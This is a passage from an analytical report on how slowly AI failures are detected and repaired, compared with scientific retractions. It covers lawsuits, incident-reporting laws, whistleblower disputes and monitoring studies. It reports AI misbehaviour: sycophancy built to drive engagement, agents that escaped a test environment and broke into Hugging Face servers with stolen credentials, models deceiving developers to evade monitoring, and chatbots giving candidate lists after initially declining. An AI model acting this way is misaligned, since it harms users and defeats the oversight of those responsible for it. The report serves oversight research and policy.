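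State governments moved more slowly. After the Connecticut suit, 42 attorneys general wrote to the major AI companies demanding stronger safeguards and testing, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. Kentucky's suit against Character.AI in 2026 was the first state action against an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and eight more states sued on 14 October.

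Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to imitate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. They also allege that ChatGPT has reinforced delusions, given dangerous medical advice and in some cases encouraged people to harm themselves or others. They want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and impose penalties.

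Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states' suits share the same lawyers and contain large identical passages. The states therefore did not each discover the problem independently.

*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026 and says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT. The harms described in the suits are alleged, and the filing dates show when people went to court rather than when anyone first noticed the harm.

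One point in dispute is when OpenAI first noticed the problem. Florida's attorney general claims that the company suppressed internal safety warnings, according to PBS's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026). If he is right, much of the delay came after the company knew about the risk. OpenAI had recognised the general danger by May 2025, when it wrote in its account of the flattery problem that sycophancy could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. The company had removed one bad update within days, but 17 months later the states were alleging that excessive agreeableness was part of the product's design.

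The harm a chatbot has caused is also hard to estimate from individual deaths. Worldwide, about nine people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in 2025 had the same rate, about 45,000 of them would have died by suicide in a year even if the chatbot had no influence. A chatbot that raised or lowered that rate by 1 percent would cause or prevent about 450 deaths a year. That many extra deaths would be a disaster, but either change would be almost invisible in national statistics.

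Conversation records can help in a particular case because they show what the chatbot wrote and how the person replied. To estimate the overall effect, researchers would need to follow large groups of users over time or compare people who received different versions of a model. Lawsuits will reveal some terrible cases, but they can't show how common those cases are.

### Errors that only a test finds

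A voter who asks a chatbot for a registration deadline usually doesn't know the right answer. If the chatbot gives a date that is a week too late, the reply looks normal and the voter has no reason to complain. To catch such errors, someone has to ask questions with known answers and check the replies, which is a form of systematic detection.

In early 2024, researchers and election officials tested five chatbots. Four of them wrongly said that Nevada voters could not register in the final weeks before the election, according to Fortune (2024). Nevada had allowed people to register on election day since 2019, so the mistake had little to do with recent changes in the law.

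Two and a half years later, a much larger test found the same kind of error. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good hired a consultancy to ask seven AI services common voter questions, using the wording of popular Google searches. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the project had collected 151,872 answers by late October 2026. In an October sample, 13.9 percent of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. The researchers judged that 5.9 percent could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day.

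Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to a third of voting questions, Microsoft's Copilot to a quarter and ChatGPT to a tenth. The services refused or failed to answer 32 percent of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14 percent of the same questions in English.

The findings reached a wide audience on 2 November, the day before the election, when the public broadcaster NPR reported them in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (NPR and McQue, 2026). Anthropic replied that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The researchers said they had compared answers from that interface and the ordinary website and found them similar, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). Microsoft said it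 had improved Copilot's answers on elections.

In a small test, NPR also asked five chatbots to recommend candidates in New York. All five declined at first, but four supplied lists within two or three more prompts. All five would have passed a test that stopped after the first question.

For most of these errors, nobody knows when the failure began. A wrong answer may date from the model's release, from a later change to its search tool, or from the day a state moved a deadline. In the last case, the answer became false while the chatbot stayed the same, which has no real equivalent in scientific publishing. Companies can reduce this risk by connecting a model to a source that someone keeps up to date. OpenAI did this before the 2026 election with information compiled by the group Democracy Works, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026).

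Repeated tests don't yet show whether chatbots are getting better at election questions. A study reported in May 2026 found at least one factual error in nearly 36 percent of election answers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). That figure isn't comparable with October's 13.9 percent because the two studies asked different questions of different services. The States United Democracy Center (2026) repeated its own test, in the autumn of 2025 and the following winter. It found some improvement, but the chatbots still sent people to their state's official election website less than half of the time.

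Even a quick correction can come too late for an election. The nonprofit published its October results eight days before the vote, after registration had closed in many states.

#### Two older cases from medicine

Deliberate tests have also exposed failures in simpler AI systems that had been in use for years. American hospitals and insurers used a commercial program to choose patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) compared the program's scores with patients' records from 2013 to 2015. The program predicted how much a patient's care would cost, assuming that sicker people's care costs more. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program underestimated Black patients' needs. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients selected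 for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

The program predicted costs well, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have found anything wrong. Obermeyer's team found the bias because it had records of patients' actual illnesses and compared groups. No individual patient could have found it, since people who missed out on extra care didn't know their scores.

Many American hospitals used a program made by Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on patients treated at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. It had failed to flag 67 percent of the patients who developed sepsis, and it performed much worse than Epic had reported. The result was published at least two and a half years after the first of these patients was treated. Doctors can easily overlook this kind of failure because they see no alert either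 when the program misses sepsis or when a patient doesn't have it.

### From decision to repair

A company can usually act quickly once it has decided to. OpenAI concluded on a Sunday that its GPT-4o update was a mistake, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

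A repair can take longer when other companies also deliver the model. According to FAUN.dev, Anthropic fixed its routing fault on 4 September 2025, but completed the fix on Google's cloud service on 16 September and on Amazon's on 18 September. Some customers may therefore have waited two more weeks.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, released in November 2026, gives the shortest published time for stopping a research model's output. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that a central system called the Control Room can stop the output within 35 seconds of an order to halt the job. The order acts on the servers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. If the Control Room fails, output from the most capable research models also stops.

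Two months earlier, on 20 September, OpenAI's monitors detected within 15 minutes that a research model had reached the internet. A person began checking three minutes later, and the company stopped the job after two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. Being able to stop the job within 35 seconds would have saved little time if most of the delay came from working out what had happened and deciding what to do.

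OpenAI has since made part of that decision automatic. If its monitors detect that a research model has reached the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work without waiting for them. This is practical because the rule is simple and an unnecessary pause only delays some research. Such a rule would be harder to write for flattery or bad medical advice, and stopping ChatGPT by mistake would cut off hundreds of millions of people.

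The 35-second figure also covers research models on OpenAI's own computers, but not released products. The GPT-4o rollback is a better guide for those.

### Failures without dates

Several public databases list AI failures. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which Sean McGregor described in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2021). Its editors gather news reports about each incident and record when the harm happened and when the reports appeared. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a similar monitor that searches the news automatically.

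These records could show how long a harmful event takes to reach the press. They are less useful for measuring the time from release to detection, because they don't consistently record when the faulty version of a system went into use. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in June because of a change its developer made in January, the database may list June as the start. No published study seems to have used these databases to estimate that delay.

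Editors also add old incidents when they learn about them, so the number of entries can jump because of more failures, more press attention or a search through old news. Retractions can likewise jump after a clean-up of old papers.

The seven dated faults are an even more selective sample. They come from two companies that chose to publish detailed accounts, mostly after public complaints. Faults that nobody noticed would not appear in these accounts, and companies may have fixed others without announcing them. The same censoring problem makes retractions look quick, but here there are only seven cases and no estimate of how many are missing. The upper end of the range, 34 days, therefore can't be read as a limit on how long a fault usually lasts.

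Companies also replace their AI models often, which can end a failure before anyone finds it. For example, a model might give slightly worse answers to one group of users for a year, and its successor might happen not to. Outsiders usually can't test a model once the company has retired it, whereas a bad paper stays in the literature, where a reader may still catch it decades later.

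## Reporting deadlines and protection for AI whistleblowers

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to explain their seven dated faults. New laws in the European Union, California and New York require companies to report the most serious failures to a public authority within days. But these deadlines start when a company learns of an incident. They limit response latency, but a failure that nobody has noticed can last for years without violating them.

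### What companies must report

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. The company that provides the system must report any serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists the harms that make an incident serious:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
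- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The system can cause the harm indirectly, for example by misreading a scan and leading a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. A drop in accuracy that harms nobody doesn't count.

The provider normally has 15 days to report the incident after becoming aware of it, according to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 73* page. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of EU law that harms people across several countries. A provider that is still gathering facts can send an incomplete report first.

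The Act sets a vaguer deadline for companies with the most powerful general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. They must report serious incidents "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can choose to sign, sets deadlines of two to 15 days depending on severity, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. Signatories must then send an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

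California's SB 53 applies to developers of "frontier" models, defined as those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

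The California definition is narrow. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists harm from a "catastrophic risk" and a loss of control that causes death or injury. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, also counts if it leads to death or injury. The one category that doesn't require injury covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

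New York's RAISE Act gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Accounts differ on when the 72 hours begin. Berman and Oberfield (2025), writing before the final amendments in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, say they begin when the company determines that an incident has occurred. The trade news site CIO Dive reported that they begin when the company learns of one. A company might learn of suspicious behaviour weeks before deciding that it meets the legal definition, so the starting point could matter more than the 72-hour limit.

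| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Clock starts when the company | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days (10 for a death, 2 for infrastructure or widespread breaches) | becomes aware of the incident | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Signatories with the most powerful general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days | becomes aware of its model's involvement | August 2025 |
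| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days (24 hours for imminent danger) | discovers the incident | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | 72 hours | learns of the incident, or determines that it occurred | January 2027 |

### What changed in 2026

The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems shortly before they were due to start on 2 August 2026. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

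*Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* on ai-act-law.eu reproduces the amended list of start dates. The list doesn't mention Article 73, so on paper the reporting duty has applied since August 2026. But the EU postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so the duty doesn't yet cover any systems. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, reads the law the same way, and its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* gives the 2027 and 2028 dates for incident reporting.

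The rules for general-purpose models kept their original timetable. They took effect in August 2025, and the Commission could begin to enforce them a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and the final version on 27 March 2026. The amendments brought the act closer to California's law and gave the state's financial regulator the power to write and enforce detailed rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

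### When the clock starts

All four clocks depend on what the company knows, so the longest lawful delay has two parts:

time from failure to report = time until the company becomes aware + deadline

The law limits only how long a company can take to report a harmful fault after noticing it, not how long it can take to notice. Under a 15-day rule, a company that notices a fault five days after it begins must report it by day 20. A company that takes three years to notice a similar fault can report it 15 days later and still comply with the law.

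The draft European guidance treats large-scale discrimination as a reportable breach of fundamental rights, so it might well cover a program in Europe like the hospital program that underestimated Black patients' needs. But the provider would have had nothing to report until someone discovered the bias, which Obermeyer's team did years after the hospital program came into use.

It can also take months for a company to learn of a death. The parents of the 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI about four months after he died. If a company first learned of such a death from the lawsuit, it could meet a ten-day deadline and still report the death more than four months after it happened.

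Reporting deadlines can reasonably start when a company learns of an incident, since nobody can report what they don't know, but this rewards companies for not looking. A company that barely searches its records can truthfully report no incidents, even if a thorough search would find some that it has to report. A regulator who receives no reports therefore can't tell whether a product is safe or the company isn't monitoring it.

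#### Duties to monitor

European law partly addresses this problem. Providers of high-risk systems must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on their systems' performance throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 72* page. A provider that never looked for failures would break this rule even if it reported every incident it heard about. Signatories of the general-purpose code must also monitor news reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and outsiders a clear way to report incidents.

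These duties should speed up detection, but they don't limit how long it can take. Article 72 requires monitoring "proportionate" to the risks, without a minimum number of checks or a deadline for finding a given kind of failure.

The rule has also become weaker. The Commission was due to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026. Under the amended law, it will issue guidance that includes a template by 2 September 2027.

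California and New York rely more on outsiders. Both give the public a way to report critical safety incidents to the state, according to the California Legislature and IRMI, an insurance-education company. An outside checker can report an incident without waiting for the company to notice it. But outsiders can't see private conversations, so they will mostly find failures that show in a model's public behaviour.

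#### After the report

After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate and take corrective action "without delay", but Article 73 sets no fixed number of days. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. The draft guidance gives a business that uses a high-risk system 24 hours to tell the provider about a serious incident. If everyone uses all the time allowed, an ordinary incident would go from a hospital's discovery to official measures in about 23 days (1 for the hospital, 15 for the provider and 7 for the authority). That would be far quicker than the estimated median of 38 months that journals in Mol's cohort took to reach a decision, but the 23 days is a legal target that no one has yet tested.

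One European rule could slightly delay repairs, because it requires a provider to inform the authorities before altering a system during an investigation in a way that could hide the cause of the incident. The draft guidance includes software updates and changes to log files among the alterations to consider, so a company might have to notify the authorities before rolling back a faulty release. Sending the notice should take little time, and preserving the faulty version and its logs could help investigators work out when the failure began.

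Incident reports could also supply dates that retraction databases lack. Signatories of the European code must include a timeline of the incident, and California requires the date it occurred. But Californians can't obtain the reports through public records requests, according to CalMatters (2025). The Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised summaries from 2027, but researchers can use them to calculate delays only if the office includes the dates.

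### Deadlines for misconduct inquiries

US universities also must meet deadlines when someone accuses a federally funded health researcher of misconduct. Under the 2024 HHS rule, which they have had to follow since January 2026, a university first assesses the allegation "promptly". If the allegation is specific and credible, the university opens an inquiry to decide whether a full investigation is justified.

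| Stage | Limit under the earlier rule | Limit since 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | 60 days from its start | 90 days from its start |
| Opening an investigation | 30 days from the decision to investigate | 30 days from the decision to investigate |
| Investigation | 120 days from its start | 180 days from its start |

The current limits add up to 300 days. HHS lengthened two of them, which suggests that universities had struggled to meet the old limits. A university can take longer on an inquiry if it records its reasons, and it can ask the Office of Research Integrity to extend an investigation.

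The ten-month and 72-hour limits aren't directly comparable because they apply to different tasks. A university has to collect evidence, hear the accused person's reply, and decide whether that person committed misconduct. An AI company only has to tell the authorities that an incident happened, and can correct the details later. The AI laws don't set a deadline for deciding who was at fault.

The deadlines for scientific misconduct start even later than those for AI incidents, and neither kind limits how long a problem can go unnoticed. A company's 15 days begin when it becomes aware of an incident, while a university's 90 days begin when it opens an inquiry, after someone has complained and an official has assessed the complaint.

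The HHS rule's one limit related to detection generally excludes misconduct that took place more than six years before the university or HHS received the allegation. Exceptions apply when, for example, the researcher has continued to use the disputed work or the misconduct could harm public health. Schrag noticed the problems in the 2006 amyloid paper almost 16 years after publication, so a case like that would need an exception to fall under the federal process.

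### Protection for insiders

The deadlines depend on somebody noticing a problem, so a company's own staff matter a great deal. Insiders exposed most of the known scientific frauds that Stroebe and his colleagues collected, and AI company employees can see test results and internal messages that outsiders can't.

SB 53 protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager that the company is breaking the law or creating a catastrophic danger. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation, which is more than most people receive after complaining to a journal.

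The protection has gaps. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a risk counts as catastrophic only if it involves about fifty or more deaths or at least a billion dollars in damage. A chatbot that encourages delusions in a few vulnerable users would fall far below that threshold. Outside companies that evaluate models get no protection from retaliation. An engineer whose job has nothing to do with safety would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers employees' reports of suspected legal violations but not of dangers that are legal.

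The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. An authority that receives a report normally has to acknowledge it within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six in complicated cases. The EU's AI Office has also run an online tool for anonymous reports since November 2025. But the directive protects people who report breaches of the law, and many harmful chatbot failures may not be breaches.

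#### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell retaliation from ordinary discipline. The company had dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its investigation of a serious security incident, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

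OpenAI had disclosed the incident in July. A group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate independently. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. METR published its findings in late August.

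OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI has not published the specific violations.

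The researchers responded in a letter on 8 October and in separate posts. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting work and had not removed it when she asked. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety before the company's short-term interests. According to their letter, he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

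All three deny leaking to the news site The Information concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model. They fear that the way OpenAI handled the dismissals has made their former colleagues afraid to speak, and that the company may use the firings to justify giving outside auditors less access.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company can have a good reason to dismiss someone who mishandles confidential material, and it may be unable to discuss personnel matters freely. But a vague accusation leaves the remaining staff unsure what they can tell an auditor, so a cautious employee may say less than the rules allow, whatever OpenAI's motive was.

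California's law may not have helped. METR is neither a government authority nor a manager at OpenAI, so talking to METR doesn't clearly count as a protected report, even if the employee's job is covered. It is also unclear whether SB 53 would have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in to the state. No one is known to have died or been injured, so the incident would probably have had to count as a model deceiving its developer. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argues that AI companies alone still decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. That remains largely true even where reporting is compulsory, because California's incident reports are closed to the public.

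At the end of October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

### Bills to put evaluators inside companies

Members of Congress have proposed ways to depend less on what companies choose to notice and report. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before Congress in early December 2026. None is law, but all would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, with the power to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

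The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators could look for failures without waiting for a company to become aware of them, which none of the reporting deadlines makes possible. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would instead require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three.

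Outside auditors may be in place before government evaluators. The White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, while most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law.

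## Which lessons carry over from papers to AI outputs

Outside auditors and inspectors would be most useful if subtle AI failures otherwise go unnoticed for a long time. The history of scientific publishing gives some reason to expect this. The argument runs as follows:

1. Subtle failures in science take a long time to come to light.
2. This happens because few people look for them, the evidence is private, and acting on a suspicion is costly.
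3. AI oversight has the same problems.
4. Subtle AI failures will therefore also take a long time to come to light.

Dai, Raji and colleagues make a similar argument in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025). They point out that complaints about OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update spread widely on social media partly because the examples were funny or shocking, and they ask which subtler problems never come to light because they don't make a popular post. They draw on the reporting systems for vaccines and aviation accidents, not on retractions.

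In his 2026 essay *When Errors Become Consensus*, Jason Hu, who works on research integrity at the publisher Taylor & Francis, argues that scientific errors used to spread slowly because reviews and textbooks took years to write. He thinks this limited the damage while science corrected itself. Now, he argues, AI models repeat a flawed finding faster than a correction can follow, and retraction notices mostly don't reach them. The essay covers how errors in papers spread through AI, not how long an AI system's own errors last.

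No published work seems to have used retraction delays to predict how long AI failures will go unnoticed. That inference is original to this report, so its reliability depends on its premises.

### Do the premises hold?

There is good evidence that bad papers stay in print for a long time. Journals have probably never retracted most fabricated papers, and outside checkers sometimes find problems in papers published more than a decade earlier. There is less evidence that subtle failures last longer than obvious ones. Journals take about 50 percent longer to retract papers with data problems, but some of that time is spent investigating after somebody has noticed the problem.

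Nobody has measured how much delay each of the three causes adds. Private evidence is the best-supported cause, because Carlisle found false data far more often when he had patients' records. Lack of attention clearly matters too, since any reader could have seen the copied images that Bik found. The difficulty of acting mostly explains why journals don't retract papers that specialists already doubt. It delays detection only if people avoid looking because they expect trouble or think nothing will come of it. Predictions about how long AI failures stay unnoticed should therefore rest mainly on private evidence and lack of attention.

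The most useful source for the claim that AI oversight shares these problems is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It draws on three workshops with more than 200 participants and a review of 87 papers. Participants described a "lack of incentives to report incidents" and pressure from competitors to move fast. They also worried that reading conversations would invade users' privacy and that thorough monitoring would cost too much. These opinions from people who work in the field show that the obstacles are familiar, but not how many failures they hide or for how long.

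AI oversight also differs from science in how much the holder of the evidence wants problems found. A scientist who invents data has the only full record of what happened and a strong reason to hide it. An AI company also has a record, in its logs, but it normally wants to find bugs that annoy its customers. It has less reason to look for failures that customers enjoy or that could lead to lawsuits. Misconduct is therefore a good comparison for failures a company would rather not find, while ordinary bugs are more like honest error. A model may also behave differently during a test than in normal use.

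Even if the premises are sound, we can infer only the direction of the effect, not whether "a long time" means weeks or decades, because some differences between AI systems and journals lengthen the delay and others shorten it. The seven dated faults at OpenAI and Anthropic lasted five weeks at most, but users noticed most of them, so they provide little evidence about how long subtle faults last.

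### What speeds up detection and repair

A journal usually sees only what the authors submit, while an AI company can keep a record of every answer its servers produce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists several places where a company can watch for trouble and step in, including users' requests, the model's answers, its internal computations and the reasoning it writes out before answering. Once engineers know what a fault looks like, they can search the records for the first bad answer, which helps to date the failure.

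But logs are useful only if someone checks them for the right thing. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes a model that began writing longer answers, which took up storage and made users wait. Every answer was valid and no alarm covered length, so the staff found the change only three weeks later, while reviewing a backlog of support requests. The example combines the experience of several companies, so the three weeks isn't a measured delay.

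Engineers can also repeat a test under identical conditions, which a doctor treating a patient can't do. They can put the same question to a model a thousand times, or to the old and new versions side by side.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI tested new models on real ChatGPT conversations before release. It removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user's message and had the new model write the next answer. An AI grader then checked that answer for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The study analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

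The researchers looked at misbehaviours that became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release. Where both methods covered a misbehaviour, the rehearsal predicted the direction of change 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. The rehearsal would also have revealed "calculator hacking", OpenAI's name for a new fault in GPT-5.1, before the model's release.

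The forecasts of how often faults would occur were less reliable. For GPT-5.4, the rehearsal predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the rehearsal and the live product, such as the tools available to the model. Engineers may be able to fix these differences. It is harder to rule out that the grader shared a blind spot with the models it graded, because it was also a GPT-5 model.

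The number of users also helps with detection. A specialised paper may have only a few careful readers, while a fault in a popular chatbot can reach thousands of people on its first day, and any of them can complain.

Finally, a company can roll back a bad version on its own servers for everyone at once, but only after someone notices the fault. Releasing a change gradually can help with both detection and repair. While only some users have the new version, engineers can compare their complaints with those of other users on the same day, and fewer people are exposed if something is wrong. After its Claude Code faults, Anthropic promised gradual rollouts and longer trial periods for some changes.

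### What slows them down

AI models answer so many questions that a fault too rare for a test to find can still affect many people. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, warn that a model can give safe answers throughout a small trial and then reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. They estimate how likely each test question is to produce a bad answer, then use the trend in the highest of these probabilities to forecast what will happen with up to 1,000 times as many questions. The method works for behaviours that researchers have already thought of.

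OpenAI's rehearsal has a similar limit. Before checking the results, Williams and colleagues set out that they expected to detect a new misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least about 0.003 percent of answers, or three in 100,000. In a product that gives 100 million answers a day, a fault at that rate would affect about 3,000 of them.

Private conversations are harder to check than published papers. The rehearsal left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files and business customers' traffic, so it could miss a fault that occurs mainly in those conversations. Outsiders see even less, but they can use public collections of conversations. When the researchers tried one called WildChat, the forecasts based on it were weaker but still informative.

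Many users also can't tell that an answer is bad. A doctor who uses an AI tool to write up an appointment can check the note against the conversation they just had, but a voter who asks for a registration deadline usually has nothing to check the answer against. Other harms, like the bias in the hospital program, appear only when someone compares groups of people.

Users may even prefer the harmful answers. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgment or lead them to act against their own values. Even the most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received more thumbs-up ratings than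 average.

Some users regretted what they had done. For example, after sending personal messages that Claude had written for them, people told it things like "it wasn't me." The study mostly measured the potential for harm, because the researchers usually couldn't see what users did next.

*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) discusses the same difficulty. Studies of people who have suffered psychological harm come too late to prevent it, and they usually depend on information that isn't in the logs. The paper proposes continuously scanning a model's answers for warning signs instead. This could be much faster, but researchers still have to show that the warning signs predict harm.

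Public evidence can also go unused because nobody is collecting it. Dai, Raji and their co-authors cite an analysis showing that posts on a ChatGPT forum about using the chatbot for therapy, companionship or emotional support grew substantially after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. Anyone tracking the forum could have seen this almost as it happened. The change in how people used ChatGPT would have been a reason to look for harm, but not proof of it.

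Frequent releases leave less time to gather evidence about each version. If a company replaces its model every six months, a fault that takes a year to confirm won't be confirmed in any version before that version is replaced, even if later versions have the same fault.

Downloadable models are a special case. One participant in the workshops run by Rao and colleagues called them "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". The developer can't see most of the conversations and can't replace the copies. But anyone can keep testing a downloaded model for as long as they like, just as a reader can go back to an old paper. Outsiders may therefore detect problems more easily than with a private model, even though repair is much harder.

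### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A chatbot gives 100 million answers a day, and a new fault makes 1,000 of them harmful, or one in 100,000. Users already send the company 10,000 complaints a day about other things.

#### Counting complaints

Suppose first that the harmful answers lead to 100 extra complaints a day. The company can't detect the increase immediately, because the daily number of complaints normally varies. If complaints arrive independently, the standard deviation of the daily count is √10,000, or 100, so a day with 100 extra complaints is ordinary.

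Over a longer period the fault becomes easier to see. After *t* days there will be 100 × *t* extra complaints, while the standard deviation of the total will have grown only to 100 × √*t*. If the company waits until the extra complaints equal three standard deviations, a common threshold, then:

days to a signal = 9 × normal complaints per day ÷ (extra complaints per day)<sup>2</sup>

With 100 extra complaints a day, the wait is 9 × 10,000 ÷ 10,000, or nine days. With one extra complaint a day, it is 90,000 days, or about 246 years. Reducing the number of extra complaints by a factor of 100 makes the wait 10,000 times longer.

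The same inverse-square relationship appears in a method for finding groups of people who suffer unusual harm. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) compares a group's share of the reports with its share of the population. If the gap is half as large, the test may need about four times as many reports.

The researchers tried the method on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. Checking the reports in order of arrival, the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports, depending on its settings. It needed so few because young men were heavily overrepresented. The researchers also knew in advance which illness to look for, whereas a company with a new fault would not know what to look for.

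The formula gives an optimistic estimate for the chatbot, because on day nine the count has only about an even chance of being above the threshold. The company would also have to deal with false alarms. If it tracked 1,000 separate kinds of complaint, at least one would exceed the threshold by chance on most days.

A bigger problem is that complaints also change for reasons other than chance. If the normal number rises by 1 percent for some other reason, that adds 100 complaints a day, as many as the fault adds in the easier case. Waiting longer won't show which of the two caused the increase. If the fault adds only one complaint a day, counting complaints would in practice never reveal it, and if users like the harmful answers, there may be no extra complaints to count.

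#### Reading complaints

Reading the complaints can help much more than waiting. Suppose the staff sort complaints by subject, and the one extra complaint a day falls into a category that normally gets ten. The normal number in the formula then drops from 10,000 to 10, which cuts the wait from 90,000 days to 90.

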